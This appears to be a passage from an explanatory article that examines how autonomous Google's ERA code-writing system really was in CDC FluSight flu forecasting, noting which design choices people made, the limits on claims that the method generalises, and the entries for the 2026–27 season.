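Martinson and colleagues call their system autonomous, in contrast to the slow, manual work of expert modelling teams, which they see as an obstacle to forecasting for smaller areas and new diseases. The word is accurate for the coding part of the work, because the system writes, tests and rewrites code without a person choosing each change.

People replaced the single selected program with an ensemble, chose a score based on logarithms to optimise, and added a judge and decided what it should check. They also decided to enter two flu models and to put one of them forward. At least one of the people leading the work, Reich, had years of experience with the hubs that the system entered, and he had defended FluSight's scoring rules in print well before ERA existed.

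These choices may have mattered as much as the search. By the formula above, combining diverse programs, which takes one line of code, can cut the typical error by 20%. Human teams do this too, and several FluSight entries are ensembles. The season's score therefore reflects both the team's choices and its tools. Separating their contributions would require a public log of every human intervention.

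Dorfman and Brenner's claim that the techniques can "easily be replicated for other countries and diseases" is also untested. All three live tests took place in the United States, at state level, with counts that hospitals must report weekly. County counts are far smaller, and many countries have no comparable record of past admissions for a search to use.

An outside team could test the claim of autonomy more directly by running the system without Google's forecasters. This is becoming possible because in May Google began opening Computational Discovery, a tool built partly on ERA, to selected testers. If a health department with no modelling staff used the tool to submit forecasts to a hub and did well, that would be better evidence that it saves labour than another win by its designers.

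### The 2026–27 season

Google is taking part again, and CDC lists its model Google_SAI-FluEns among the 53 forecasts it received from 43 groups in the first week of December 2026. In all of last season, 34 teams took part. Google's FluBoostQR is not on the list, so only one Google model now contributes to CDC's ensemble. InfluPaint, the leader two seasons ago, is also missing, though teams sometimes join late.

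Several of the new entrants are individuals or little-known organisations. This is consistent with AI tools having made forecasting programs easier to write, but CDC's list does not record how entrants wrote theirs, and a name containing "AI" does not show whether AI wrote the program. If many entrants come to rely on the same few AI systems, their errors will probably become more alike, and the hub's ensemble will gain less from combining their forecasts.

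This winter is a cleaner test of Google's FluEns than last winter, because observers know in advance which Google model to watch and can compare its results with its earlier first place. The comparison will still be imperfect if Google rewrote the programs behind FluEns over the summer. Past leaders have not always kept their position. If CDC keeps to last year's timetable, it will publish its evaluation of FluEns's second season around the end of September 2027.
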